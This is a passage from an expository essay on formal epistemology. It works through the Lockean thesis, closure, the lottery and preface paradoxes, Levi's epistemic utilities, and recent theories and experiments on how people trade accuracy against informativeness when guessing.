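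Flaminio and his co-authors also show that if your beliefs are closed and the strongest one leaves n possibilities open, your credence in it must be above n/(n + 1). That means more than 2/3 for two possibilities, more than 3/4 for three, and more than 0.99 for 99. A Lockean can therefore have closure at a moderate threshold only when she has narrowed the question down to a few answers.

New evidence can restore closure. Suppose you learn something that raises your credence in "Yale or Harvard" from 0.68 to 0.75 and tells you nothing else. You keep the ratios between Yale and Harvard and between Stanford and NYU the same, so your new credences in the four schools are about 0.42, 0.33, 0.16 and 0.09. If a credence of exactly 0.75 is enough for belief, as it is in Flaminio and colleagues' version of the thesis, you now believe "Yale or Harvard" and your beliefs are closed. Flaminio and colleagues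 prove that this is the smallest change to your credences, on a standard measure, that makes the claim believable. But it would be a mistake to raise your credence just to restore closure, because without the new evidence the probability of "Yale or Harvard" is still 0.68.

### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly keep closure by comparing each answer with the most probable one. You reject an answer if its odds against the favorite are too low, and you believe that the truth is among the answers that remain. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, state the rule so that it uses the same threshold t as the Lockean thesis. You keep an answer only if

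(probability of the answer) ÷ (probability of the likeliest answer) > (1 − t)/t.

With t = 0.75, the right-hand side is 1/3, so you reject any school that is at most a third as likely as Yale. NYU's ratio is 0.12/0.38, or about 0.32, so you reject it. Stanford's is 0.53 and Harvard's is 0.79, so you keep both. Your strongest belief is again "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". With t = 0.6, you keep only schools with a ratio above 2/3, so you also reject Stanford and believe "Yale or Harvard".

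One advantage of using odds is that the odds between two answers don't change when you rule out a third. If you learn that Latif has turned down Stanford, Yale is still just over three times as likely as NYU, and you still reject NYU. In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance, so you reject none and the lottery paradox does not arise.

A serious drawback of the rule is that it can require you to believe something very improbable. With t = 0.55, you reject even Harvard and believe that Latif will go to Yale, at a credence of 0.38. You might accept that as a bold opinion, but the result is more extreme in the lottery where Steve holds five tickets and 995 other people hold one each. Steve is five times as likely to win as anyone else, so with t = 0.75 you reject all 995 rivals and believe that Steve will win, although the probability that he will is 0.005. Each rejection looks reasonable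 when you compare one rival with Steve, but together the rejected outcomes have a probability of 0.995.

You could try to repair the rule by also requiring your strongest belief to have a probability above the threshold. Douven and Rott tested this combination and found it far too sceptical in general. When the threshold is fairly low, you reject so many answers that the remaining ones seldom have enough combined probability, so you usually end up believing only what you are certain of.

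### How much can you believe?

Closure would be cheap if you could get it by believing almost nothing. In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Rott argued that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott then examined much larger cases than the three or four possibilities that philosophers had used as examples. They asked how likely it is that a person's credences allow her to believe anything of which she is not certain. To answer this, they drew credences at random, with every way of dividing the probability among the possibilities equally likely, and repeated this at least a million times for each size of problem. With a threshold of 0.9, they found these shares:

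| Number of possibilities | Lockean thesis | Lin and Kelly's rule | Leitgeb's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 possibilities, the Lockean thesis and the odds rule almost always allow some uncertain belief, but the stability theory allows one in only about 12% of cases. In 96% of those cases, you could exclude only the least likely possibility.

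These numbers depend on a demanding version of stability, in which the probability of a belief must stay above 0.9, not just 1/2, whatever compatible evidence you receive. If it only has to stay above 1/2, practically every random draw allows some uncertain belief. In the Latif case, the probability of "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" could fall to 0.63, so that belief is stable if you require 1/2 but not 0.75. With the stricter requirement, you may believe only that he will go to one of the four. Douven and Rott reply in effect that the reasons people give for a high threshold apply equally to both theories. That seems fair if the threshold is meant to set how safe a belief must be, but a defender of stability could say that a belief is safe enough if it stays more likely than not under all compatible evidence.

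The random draws are also a questionable model of real credences. People gather evidence, which often makes one possibility far more likely than the rest. Stable beliefs are easiest to find in those cases. And the test counts any uncertain belief as a success, however trivial. With 1,000 possibilities, at least one must have a probability of 0.001 or less, so a Lockean can always believe that it will not happen. A score of 1.00 therefore does not mean she can believe much that is useful.

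Even so, the simulations and the case of Steve's five tickets raise opposite problems for closure. With many possibilities, stability tends to leave you with few beliefs, and the odds rule can leave you with beliefs that are almost certainly false. Isaac Levi's older rule also keeps closure, but how much you reject depends on how much you care about information.

### Is a statistic ever enough?

The objection that belief needs more than statistical evidence applies even before a Lockean combines any beliefs. If it is right, you shouldn't believe of any single ticket that it will lose. Staffel reports that people often support this intuition by asking why you would buy a ticket, or keep it, if you could rationally believe that it will lose.

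A Lockean can easily explain why you might buy a lottery ticket that you believe will lose. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $2,000. The ticket is worth $2 on average, so you have a reason to buy it. It also sounds wrong to tell someone "your ticket lost" before the draw is announced, but that may be because of the rules for assertion, not the rules for belief.

Lara Buchak's example is harder to answer. Someone stole your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. Your only other evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, which is above a threshold of 0.75 or even 0.9. Yet it seems wrong to blame him on that basis, and many people would say you should not believe he did it either. You could blame him if a witness said he took the phone, even if the witness was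 no more reliable than the statistic.

The law seems to draw the same distinction. Douven and Rott mention that some legal scholars interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt as a probability of 0.9, and that one study found judges tend to convict once they are about 80% certain. On either figure, the statistic about phones would be enough to convict Jake, but no court should convict him on that statistic alone.

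The Lockean can agree that blame and punishment require more than high credence, but deny that belief does. You can strongly suspect someone without being entitled to accuse him. This reply works well for a court, which has to justify its verdict to the accused. It is less convincing for private beliefs, since "I think Jake took it" already sounds unfair to Jake. The Lockean has to say that the thought is reasonable on the evidence and that the unfairness comes from something else, perhaps the thought's effect on Jake or how readily people act on it.

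On Martin Smith's account of what the statistic lacks, evidence justifies a belief when it would be abnormal for the evidence to be true and the belief false, meaning that this would call for an explanation. In the earlier example, your friend tells you that Latif has turned down NYU. If Latif then goes there anyway, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps your friend lied, misheard him, or did not know that he had changed his mind. But if you relied only on the records of past applicants, no special explanation would be needed, since 12% of applicants like him go to NYU. So your friend's word justifies you in believing that he will not go, but the records do not, even if your credence is 0.88 in both cases.

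On this account, you aren't permitted to believe that your lottery ticket will lose, because some ticket has to win and it would be no stranger for yours to win than for any other. Closure also holds, because if an error in either of two beliefs would need explaining, so would an error in their conjunction, which would have to come from an error in at least one of them.

But a normality norm can permit the riskier of two beliefs and forbid the safer one. You may believe your friend, with a 12% chance of error, but not that your ticket will lose, with a 0.1% chance of error. The preface case is worse. The historian checked all her claims, so an error in any of them would need explaining. She may therefore believe each claim and, by closure, that the entire book is correct, even though her credence in that is 0.05. She is not permitted to believe that the book contains a mistake if her only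 reason is how often careful authors make them. A Lockean would say the opposite on both points, and presumably most historians would too.

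## Should a theory of belief reward bold claims?

Stability, the odds rule and normality all limit what you may believe, but like the plain threshold, they do not reward a claim for being specific. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists cannot choose theories by such rules, because the theories they value most are improbable.

### Popper on content and improbability

The claim "every planet moves in an ellipse" rules out more than "Mars moves in an ellipse", so there are more ways for it to be false. It also implies the claim about Mars, so it cannot be more probable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) and later works, Popper concluded that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is. Scientists look for theories that rule out a great deal and then try hard to refute them. If they wanted only high probability, they would do best to repeat what they had already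 observed, or to say nothing.

This shows that high probability cannot be the only thing that makes a theory worth proposing. It does not show that content is a reason to believe a theory, and Popper did not think it was. He regarded even well-tested theories as conjectures. A Bayesian, who describes scientific reasoning in terms of credences, can agree that bold hypotheses are worth testing. Suppose you can phone one admissions office and ask whether Latif has accepted its offer. A call to Yale has a 38% chance of settling where he will go, and a call to NYU only a 12% chance. "Yale" is therefore the best of the four hypotheses to test, although it is probably false and you need not believe it.

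Rudolf Carnap thought that the main task of inductive logic was to work out how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey went further and held that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but only supply other people with probabilities. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel reports in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (1981) that Jeffrey himself saw that this does not look much like science. Textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Hempel adds that even to calculate probabilities, scientists have to accept their reports of the evidence.

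### Hempel's epistemic utilities

If scientists do accept hypotheses, they need a rule for it. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, treated acceptance as a decision, with values that reflect only the aims of pure research. He called these values epistemic utilities. Let m be the amount of new information that a claim would add to what scientists already accept. Accepting the claim gains m if it is true and loses m if it is false, and suspending judgment gains nothing. If the probability of the claim is c, the expected value of accepting it is

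cm − (1 − c)m = m(2c − 1).

This is positive whenever c is above 1/2, however large or small m is. More content increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so it never changes the decision, even though it was supposed to count in favor of a claim. If we measure m by the share of schools excluded, the expected value of "Yale or Harvard" is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 and that of "Yale" is 0.75 × (−0.24) = −0.18. You accept the first and reject the second, as you would with a threshold of one half.

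As with a threshold of 0.6, you also accept, for each school, that Latif will not go there, so your accepted statements are inconsistent. Hempel had required that accepted statements be consistent and include whatever follows from them, so his rule broke his own conditions. He called the rule "far too liberal" for pure science, and in 1981 he added that it leads back to the lottery paradox.

Hempel blamed his narrow measure of value and suggested that scientists also care about simplicity and explanatory power. But adding these to m would not change the rule, because anything you gain by being right and lose in equal measure by being wrong cancels out in the same way. To get a different rule, you have to change either the balance between gain and loss or the options you choose among.

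An earlier version of the theory, which Hempel and Isaac Levi developed independently, limited the options. *Potential Answers* (Olsson 2006) explains that you could either accept one complete answer or suspend judgment entirely. This prevents contradictions because you accept at most one answer. But it also rules out "Yale or Harvard", and since "Yale" has a negative expected value, you would have to suspend judgment about Latif.

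### Levi's rule

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi allowed partial answers as well as complete ones. You choose a single strongest answer, which may be any combination of complete answers, and accept whatever follows from it, so closure holds by design. In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi (2005) restates the theory and points out that a person who cared only about avoiding error would never answer anything.

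Levi gives truth a weight a and information a weight 1 − a. If i is the informativeness of an answer, a true answer is worth a + (1 − a)i and a false one is worth (1 − a)i. An answer with probability P therefore has expected value aP + (1 − a)i. Levi also requires that no false answer be worth more than any true one, so a must be at least 1/2.

Dividing by a does not change which answer is best, and it leaves P + qi, where q = (1 − a)/a lies between 0 and 1. Since i is 1 minus the share of complete answers left open, we can also drop a constant q from every answer. With n complete answers in all, this gives

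value = P − q × (number of complete answers left open ÷ n).

Levi calls q the degree of boldness. The table shows the values for Latif, with the best answer for each q in bold.

| Answer | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.305 | 0.23 | 0.155 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.38 | **0.23** |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.655 | **0.43** | 0.205 |
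| One of the four | **1.00** | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.10 |

You can find the best answer without such a table. Each school you leave open adds its probability to the answer's value and subtracts q/n. So the rule rejects a school exactly when its probability is below q/n, which here is q/4. It rejects NYU when q is above 0.48 and Stanford when q is above 0.80. Rejecting Harvard would require q to be above 1.20, which Levi does not allow. So the rule never leads you to "Yale" alone, however bold you are.

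Under Levi's rule, you never reject an answer whose probability is at least 1/n, where n is the number of complete answers. In a fair lottery every ticket has that probability, so you reject none of them and the lottery paradox does not arise. But the rule can still lead to improbable beliefs. In the lottery where Steve holds 480 tickets and 520 people hold one each, there are 521 complete answers, and you reject all of Steve's rivals once q is above 0.521. You then accept that Steve will win, with a probability of 0.48. If he holds only five tickets and 995 people hold one each, you accept that he will win once q is above 0.996, although the probability is 0.005. Lin and Kelly's odds rule gave the same result at a moderate threshold, while Levi's rule gives it only when q is close to 1, though Levi counts those values as permissible.

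Levi also allows you to apply the rule repeatedly. After you reject Stanford and NYU, your credences become about 0.56 in Yale and 0.44 in Harvard. Two complete answers remain, so you reject Harvard if 0.44 is below q/2, that is, if q is above about 0.88. The limit on "Yale" therefore holds only if you apply the rule once.

This second round is possible because, for Levi, accepting an answer means becoming certain of it. Certainty is a much stronger state than belief as Foley or Dorst understands it. A person with q = 0.9 who starts with a credence of 0.38 that Latif will go to Yale becomes certain of it after applying the rule twice.

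### How to divide the question

The results of Levi's rule depend heavily on which question you ask. If you ask only whether Latif will go to Yale, there are two complete answers, so you reject "yes" when its probability, 0.38, is below q/2, that is, when q is above 0.76. With q = 0.9, you would accept "not Yale" in answer to this question, but "Yale or Harvard" if you asked where Latif will go. Together these answers imply "Harvard", which has a probability of 0.30.

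The order of the questions also matters. If you first ask which school Latif will choose and apply the rule once, you become certain of "Yale or Harvard", and your credence in "Yale" rises to about 0.56. If you then ask whether he will go to Yale, you reject "no", because its probability of 0.44 is below 0.45, and become certain that he will go there. With the same evidence and boldness, you would have become certain that he will not go to Yale if you had started with the second question.

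Requiring people always to use the more detailed question would not solve the problem, because a question can always be more detailed, as Levi himself insists, and extra detail can make you rule out the most likely school. Suppose Yale would put Latif in one of ten equally likely halls, and you ask which school he will choose and, if it is Yale, which hall. There are now 13 complete answers, and each hall has a probability of 0.038. Once q is above about 0.49, you reject every hall, and so become certain that Latif will not attend Yale, even though it is his most likely choice.

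Levi can avoid this because he lets complete answers count unequally. He replaces the share of answers left open with a measure M, which divides a total weight of 1 among the answers according to how much the inquirer would gain by rejecting each one. If each Yale hall gets a weight of 1/40, Yale as a whole still has a weight of 1/4, and you reject none of its halls. An answer that is simpler or explains more can get a smaller weight, which makes it harder to reject.

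M must differ from the inquirer's credences. Levi departs here from Popper and Carnap, who measured content by improbability. If M equaled P, the value of an answer would be P − qP, or (1 − q)P, and "One of the four" would be at least as good as every other answer, however bold the inquirer was. So the opposition between content and probability that Popper described does not by itself justify any bold belief. The inquirer also needs a reason to care more about excluding some answers than others.

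Olsson doubts that "Yale or Harvard" is an answer, since a person who wants the name of the school will keep asking after she hears it. Levi replies that anyone who permits suspending judgment among all the candidates in an election should also permit suspending it between two of them. This convinces Olsson that such options should be allowed, but not that they should be called answers, and his objection does not challenge the rule itself.

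### Who sets the boldness?

Olsson gives an example in which a scientist's boldness determines whether she does an experiment. A chemist wants to know what color a liquid will turn. Her credence is 0.90 in red, 0.09 in white and 0.01 in blue. If her boldness is q = 0.3, she rejects both white and blue, and concludes that the liquid will turn red without doing the experiment. If q = 0.2, she rejects only blue and might decide to do the experiment.

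Levi's theory gives no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.2. He leaves the choice to the inquirer, much as James left the balance between gaining truth and avoiding error to temperament. Patrick Maher's related theory in *Betting on Theories* (1993) also lets scientists differ in how they value truth and information. Maher defines accepting a theory as being in the state of mind that a sincere assertion of it expresses. This state differs from high credence, and a scientist can accept a theory while thinking it is probably false.

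This freedom is easier to tolerate for Maher's state than for Levi's. Two scientists can sincerely advocate different theories on the same evidence, and science may even benefit. But for Levi, if q is 0.47 for one person and 0.49 for another, only the second becomes certain that Latif will not go to NYU, which is a large difference to result from such a small difference in boldness. One remedy is to report the value of q at which you would reject each school, 0.48 for NYU and 0.80 for Stanford, without choosing a value of q yourself. Levi uses these numbers to define degrees of belief, but he thinks they would be useless to someone who never went on to accept an answer.

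### Is informativeness an epistemic value?

If a bold answer is better only because it is useful, the theory may be about action rather than what the evidence supports. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments when they accept hypotheses, because they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. In Hempel's version of Rudner's example, a firm needs stronger evidence that its tablets are safe than that its belt buckles are sound. Jeffrey replied that a single hypothesis has many uses. A vet treating a pet and a doctor treating a child might need different amounts of evidence that the same tablets are safe, so there is no single threshold for accepting that hypothesis.

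Hempel responded by separating epistemic values from moral and practical ones. A researcher with nothing at stake still wants a true and detailed account of the world, and the answer "one of the four" does not satisfy a person who is simply curious about Latif. This seems right, but the two kinds of value are hard to separate. People choose questions out of curiosity, and they are often curious about what affects them. Levi's measure M can reflect simplicity or explanatory power, but he says it could also reflect how well an answer suits a political or theological agenda. A person who found an answer harder to reject because it suited such an agenda would not be pursuing knowledge in Hempel's sense.

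Some philosophers recognize only one epistemic value. Richard Pettigrew, in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), takes James's two commands to mean that only the accuracy of beliefs matters. Hans Rott, in *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), finds two basic values in Levi's work but notes that only information counts in Levi's account of how to give up beliefs.

If beliefs must be closed under entailment, accuracy alone favors specific answers to some extent. A person who believes "Yale or Harvard" must also believe the three weaker claims that follow from it, such as "not NYU". If she is right, she has four true beliefs, and if she is wrong, she has two true and two false ones. Suppose each true belief gains 1 and each false one loses 2. Since her probability of being right is 0.68, her expected score is 0.68 × 4 − 0.32 × 2 = 2.08. Someone who believes only "one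 of the four" scores 1, and someone whose strongest belief is "Yale" can expect 0.56. The moderately specific answer therefore does best here, even though the scoring counts only truth and falsity.

### Closure from outside

A Lockean can do slightly better with the same scores. If she also believes "not Harvard" (0.70), she expects to gain another 0.70 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.10. This breaks closure, which would require her to believe "Yale" as well. But if accuracy is all that counts, she has no reason to refuse the extra 0.10. This fits Dorst's claim that the theories of Levi, Hempel and Maher would be Lockean if they did not require closure.

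Levi's own formula supports the diagnosis. If you compare each claim separately with suspending judgment, you should believe it when

P > 1 − q × informativeness.

This is a Lockean rule whose threshold falls as a claim becomes more informative. With q = 0.9, the threshold is 0.325 for "Yale" and 0.775 for "not Harvard". You would believe that Latif will go to Yale (probability 0.38) without believing that he won't go to Harvard (probability 0.70), even though the first implies the second. Levi's theory rules out this combination only because it requires you to choose all your beliefs about the question together.

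Levi's reason for closure is that accepted claims become certain, and certainty obeys closure. Dorst can agree, because he says the same about being sure. But then Levi's rule is about when to become sure, and it seems much too permissive for that. With q = 0.5, Latif's aunt would become certain that he isn't going to NYU and would rent out the spare room, at an expected loss of $320 by her original credences. She could avoid this by being less bold, but then her beliefs would depend on the money at stake. She can say where she thinks he will go while being certain only that it will be one of the four.

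## How do people trade accuracy against informativeness when they guess?

Levi's rule seemed too permissive about when to become certain, but the idea behind it may suit a weaker state, in which a person settles on an answer without ruling out the others. Recent theorists of guessing start with the answers people find natural and work out what a person would have to value to give them.

### Which guesses sound right

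Dorst and Mandelkern collect several patterns in how people guess, most of which they credit to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1982 work and to the philosopher Ben Holguín. As the "Yale" example showed, a natural guess may be more likely to be false than true, and may stop being natural when the question changes. People can also choose how specific to be, since "Yale", "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" all sound reasonable.

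But you can't reasonably skip a school that is more likely than one you name. "Yale or Stanford" is an odd guess because it leaves out Harvard. "Harvard" and "not Yale", which amounts to "Harvard, Stanford or NYU", are odd because they leave out Yale. Holguín's filtering condition is that if a guess includes one complete answer, it must include every complete answer that is more probable. Of the 15 possible combinations of the four schools, only four meet this condition: the most likely school, the two most likely, the three most likely, and all four.

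No single threshold of probability produces this pattern. A threshold low enough to allow "Yale" (0.38) would also allow "Harvard or Stanford" (0.50), "Yale or Stanford" (0.58) and "not Yale" (0.62). Any threshold high enough to exclude these would exclude "Yale" as well. A rule that people should name the most probable complete answer would forbid "Yale or Harvard". A Lockean who lets the threshold vary from claim to claim can fit all the judgments, but she still has to explain why the threshold should be so much lower for "Yale" than for "not Yale".

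### A formula for the trade-off

Dorst and Mandelkern treat a guess as a gamble whose payoff is how well it answers the question. If a guess has probability P, and is worth V₁ if true and V₀ if false, its expected value is

P × V₁ + (1 − P) × V₀.

They require that any true guess be worth more than any false one, and that a guess's value depend only on its truth and its informativeness, the share of complete answers it excludes. Filtering follows from these two conditions alone. If you replace Stanford with Harvard in "Yale or Stanford", the guess still excludes half the schools, but its probability rises from 0.58 to 0.68, so the new guess must be better. Irrelevant additions make a guess worse for the same reason, since they lower its probability without excluding another school.

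To compare guesses that name different numbers of schools, they need a more specific measure. They give every false guess a value of 0. If Latif goes to NYU, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" have both excluded the right answer, and neither seems closer to it than the other. They then let J stand for how much a person values informativeness. A true guess that excludes nothing is worth 1, and the value of a true guess approaches J as the share of answers it excludes approaches 1. Raising J to the power of the informativeness satisfies both conditions, so

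expected value = P × J^informativeness.

J, named after James, is at least 1. If it equals 1, only probability matters. The table shows the expected values for Latif, with the best guess for each value of J in bold.

| Guess | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
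| One of the four | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each step up the table excludes one more school and so multiplies the value of a true guess by J^(1/4). "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is better than "one of the four" when 0.88 × J^(1/4) is above 1, so J must be above (1/0.88)⁴, or about 1.67. "Yale or Harvard" is better still when J is above (0.88/0.68)⁴, or about 2.80, and "Yale" is best when J is above (0.68/0.38)⁴, or about 10.25. A single application of Levi's rule could never lead to "Yale", however bold the inquirer, but some values of J do make it the best guess under this formula. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that, for any question and any number of its complete answers, some value of J makes a guess that combines that many answers best.

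This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because you can explain any filtered guess by choosing a suitable J afterwards. Dorst and Mandelkern therefore add the hypothesis that people prefer a J that makes one guess stand out from its rivals. Suppose the probabilities were 40% each for Yale and Harvard and 10% each for Stanford and NYU. "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would pass the filtering test, but it would sound odd, because replacing Stanford with NYU gives an equally good guess whatever J is. "Yale or Harvard" can be 1.33 times as valuable as its nearest rival. They present this preference as a tendency, not a rule, since it is fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads.

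### Belief as the best guess

Holguín proposes that believing something, relative to a question, means having a best guess about that question that entails it. With J = 5, your best guess about Latif is "Yale or Harvard", so you believe that, and also that he won't go to Stanford and that he won't go to NYU. These beliefs all follow from one guess, so they cannot contradict each other, and you believe whatever follows from them together. A Lockean with a threshold of 0.75 could have the last two beliefs but not the first. Holguín restores closure, as Leitgeb and Levi did, but he sets no minimum probability. On his view, you can think that Latif will go to Yale however unlikely that is, as long as no other school is more likely.

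A belief of this kind is too weak to serve as a premise in many decisions. If the aunt's J is 2, her best guess entails that Latif won't need her spare room in New York, but she would still be unwise to rent it out. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that guesses are useful for planning. People can't plan for every possibility, so they suppose that their guess is true and plan in detail on that basis, while keeping the other possibilities in mind. If you guess "Yale", you can look for apartments in New Haven. If you guess "Yale or Harvard", you can at least check flights to the Northeast. Good poker players similarly assume that an opponent holds one of a range of hands, while weaker players mistakenly settle on a single hand.

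On this account, guesses help people plan in a way that credences alone may not, whereas Dorst had earlier argued, in defending the Lockean thesis, that belief adds nothing to credence. The account also explains why a guess should be both probable and informative. Planning is wasted if the guess is false, and a vague guess doesn't narrow down the planning much. But if guesses are for planning, the best J ought to depend on how much effort planning takes and what you lose by planning for the wrong outcome. Dorst and Mandelkern deny that J responds to practical stakes in any straightforward way, so they would need to explain why the purpose of guessing affects J but the stakes of a particular guess do not. They offer the planning account only as speculation.

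### Is this the right measure of informativeness?

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the general idea but objects to the formula. When J is 4, "heads" and "heads or tails" are equally good guesses about a fair coin, because "heads" scores 0.5 × 4^(1/2) = 1 and "heads or tails" also scores 1. For a fair die, the same J gives 0.53 for one face, 1 for all six and 1.06 for any four, so the best guess names four faces chosen arbitrarily. We might instead expect someone who is indifferent between the two coin guesses to be indifferent between naming one face of the die and naming all six. Skipper thinks there should be a neutral attitude to risk on which all guesses are equally good whenever the complete answers are equally likely. He compares this to fair bets. A bet on one face of the die that pays $6 and a bet on two faces that pays $3 are each worth $1 on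 average.

His other objection is that irrelevant alternatives can change which guess is better. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and one other player has 1%. With J = 5, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". But if the last 1% is divided equally among many players, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes better once there are 159 players in all, although neither man's chances have changed. This happens because the formula depends on the share of players that a guess excludes, and in a large field, excluding Mickelson barely increases that share.

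Skipper measures specificity by log(n/c), where n is the number of complete answers and c is the number the guess leaves open. The value of a guess is then P × J^log(n/c), which with natural logarithms equals P × (n/c)^log J. Whether one guess beats another no longer depends on n, which solves the golf problem. When J equals e, about 2.72, the value is P × n/c, which is 1 for every guess if the complete answers are equally likely. In the Latif case, the best guess still narrows from four schools to one as J rises, but it now changes when J is about 1.56, 1.89 and 2.32.

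The new measure also has an awkward consequence. At the neutral point, the value of a guess is proportional to the average probability of the answers it names, so the best guess is always the single favorite. In the lottery where Steve holds five tickets and 995 other people hold one each, the best guess under Skipper's formula changes directly from "one of them" to "Steve" when J is about 2.15, so even a slightly cautious guesser would name a man with a 0.5% chance. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "Steve" is the best guess only if J is above 10^78, which fits better with the usual reply that you have no idea who will win. But at a more ordinary J of 10, the best guess under their formula names Steve and about 428 of his rivals, and nobody would guess that either.

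Skipper's measure also leaves less freedom to choose how specific to be. If three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, each of the three filtered guesses is best for some J. If the chances are 50%, 26% and 24%, naming the first two is not best for any J. Skipper thinks this may be right, since it seems arbitrary to include one horse and leave out another that is nearly as likely to win. Dorst and Mandelkern call such a guess odd but permissible.

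Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, treat probability and specificity as two separate goals and do not use J. They compare guesses as economists and engineers compare products by price and quality. A guess is permissible unless some alternative is at least as good on both goals and better on one. "Yale or Stanford" is not permissible, because "Yale or Harvard" is equally specific and more probable. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both permissible, because the first is more specific and the second is more probable. In the Latif case, the permissible guesses are exactly the four that pass the filtering test.

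The patterns in what people find natural therefore provide little evidence about the formula. Anyone who wants a guess to be both likely and specific will respect filtering, however they weigh the two. Linnemann and Azhar don't say which of the permissible guesses you should make, and they think that depends on the guesser and the context. To decide among the formulas, we would need to know which permissible guesses people choose and how they rank the impermissible ones.

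### Two guesses in one inquiry

All these theories let you guess "Yale" when the question is where Latif will go and "no" when it is whether he will go to Yale, even if J stays the same. With J = 12, "Yale" is the best answer to the first question, while "no" has an expected value of 2.15 as an answer to the second, against 1.32 for "yes". Teague's *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* treats the two guesses as part of a single investigation. If you can't tell where Latif will go, it often makes sense to divide the question into smaller ones and start by asking whether he will go to Yale. That strategy seems to make sense only if your answer to the smaller question constrains your answer to the larger one, but here you would guess that he won't go to Yale and then guess that he will.

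Dorst and Mandelkern note that if you have just said "Yale" and someone asks "So you think he'll go to Yale?", you will naturally say yes, because the earlier question is still under discussion. Teague replies that this context-dependence can't remove the conflict when the person has both questions explicitly in mind. It sounds wrong to say that your best guess is that Latif won't go to Yale, but that you wonder whether he will go to Harvard, Stanford, NYU or Yale.

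The problem is the lottery paradox in another form. If you take the schools one at a time, your best guess is "no" for each of them, and you have eliminated every place Latif could go. Holguín's proposal therefore gives you closure within a question but not across questions. Teague leaves the puzzle unsolved. One possible reply is that dividing a question works best when you find out the answers to its parts. In Twenty Questions, Teague's example of the strategy, another player tells you the answers. If you only guess that Latif won't go to Yale, you haven't learned anything that justifies crossing Yale off the list. That explains why you shouldn't combine the guesses, but it also means that you can't reason from your beliefs without remembering which question each one answered.

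### Guesses about colored balls

Psychologists have compared the trade-off with another explanation of why people avoid vague guesses. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) propose in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* that a guess is a compressed summary of a set of probabilities. Suppose you think that Germany has a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. If you say "Germany or Italy", a listener will infer that Italy's chances are better than France's. "Any of them might win" suggests that their chances are about equal. "Germany or France" gives a more accurate picture of these probabilities, even though it leaves out two countries.

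Quillien and Lucas (2022) give a simple version of the calculation in *The logic of guesses*. The listener divides 90% of the probability equally among the options you name and spreads the other 10% equally over all the options. From "Yale or Harvard", she would infer 47.5% for each of those schools and 2.5% for each of the other two. The model then measures how far her probabilities, g₁, g₂ and so on, are from your own credences, p₁, p₂ and so on. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ/gᵢ). A smaller distance means a better guess.

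For Latif, the distance is 0.08 for "one of the four", 0.13 for "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", 0.38 for "Yale or Harvard" and 1.01 for "Yale". Without any adjustment, then, the vaguest guess is best. To allow for people who prefer shorter guesses, Quillien and Lucas let a speaker first exaggerate the differences between credences, by raising each one to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the power is 2, the credences become 50%, 31%, 14% and 5%, and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is best. The power plays much the same role as J, so this model also needs a number for how bold the speaker is.

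Dorst and Mandelkern's biased coin example is a problem for the idea that people guess in order to inform a listener, because "heads" is the right guess even when it gives no one any information. Quillien and colleagues can reply that a guess may also be a summary for the guesser's own use, for instance one that is easier to remember than a full set of probabilities.

Quillien and Lucas ran two studies in which participants looked at boxes containing 12 balls in four colors and rated guesses about the color of a ball drawn at random. Each guess named one, two, three or all four colors, and participants rated it from 1 to 9. In one study, 38 people each saw 13 boxes. In the other, 39 people each saw 10 boxes and imagined talking to a friend who couldn't see inside. Most participants gave higher ratings to more probable guesses, so they rated "any of the four colors" best. A substantial minority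 preferred shorter guesses when one or two colors dominated. The trade-off formula and the compression model fitted the ratings about equally well when each had a parameter fitted to each participant.

People behaved differently when they composed their own guesses. In an experiment reported in *Experimenting With Guesses*, Quillien (2025) let participants guess by clicking on one to four color names. When there were three balls of each color, nearly everyone named all four colors. When there were nine balls of one color and one of each of the others, most people named only the dominant color, although that guess had a 25% chance of being wrong. When the four colors had six, three, two and one balls, about half of the participants named one color and half named two. This supports the claim that people give up probability for specificity when they make guesses. The earlier ratings suggest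 that they may judge by probability alone when they evaluate a list of guesses.

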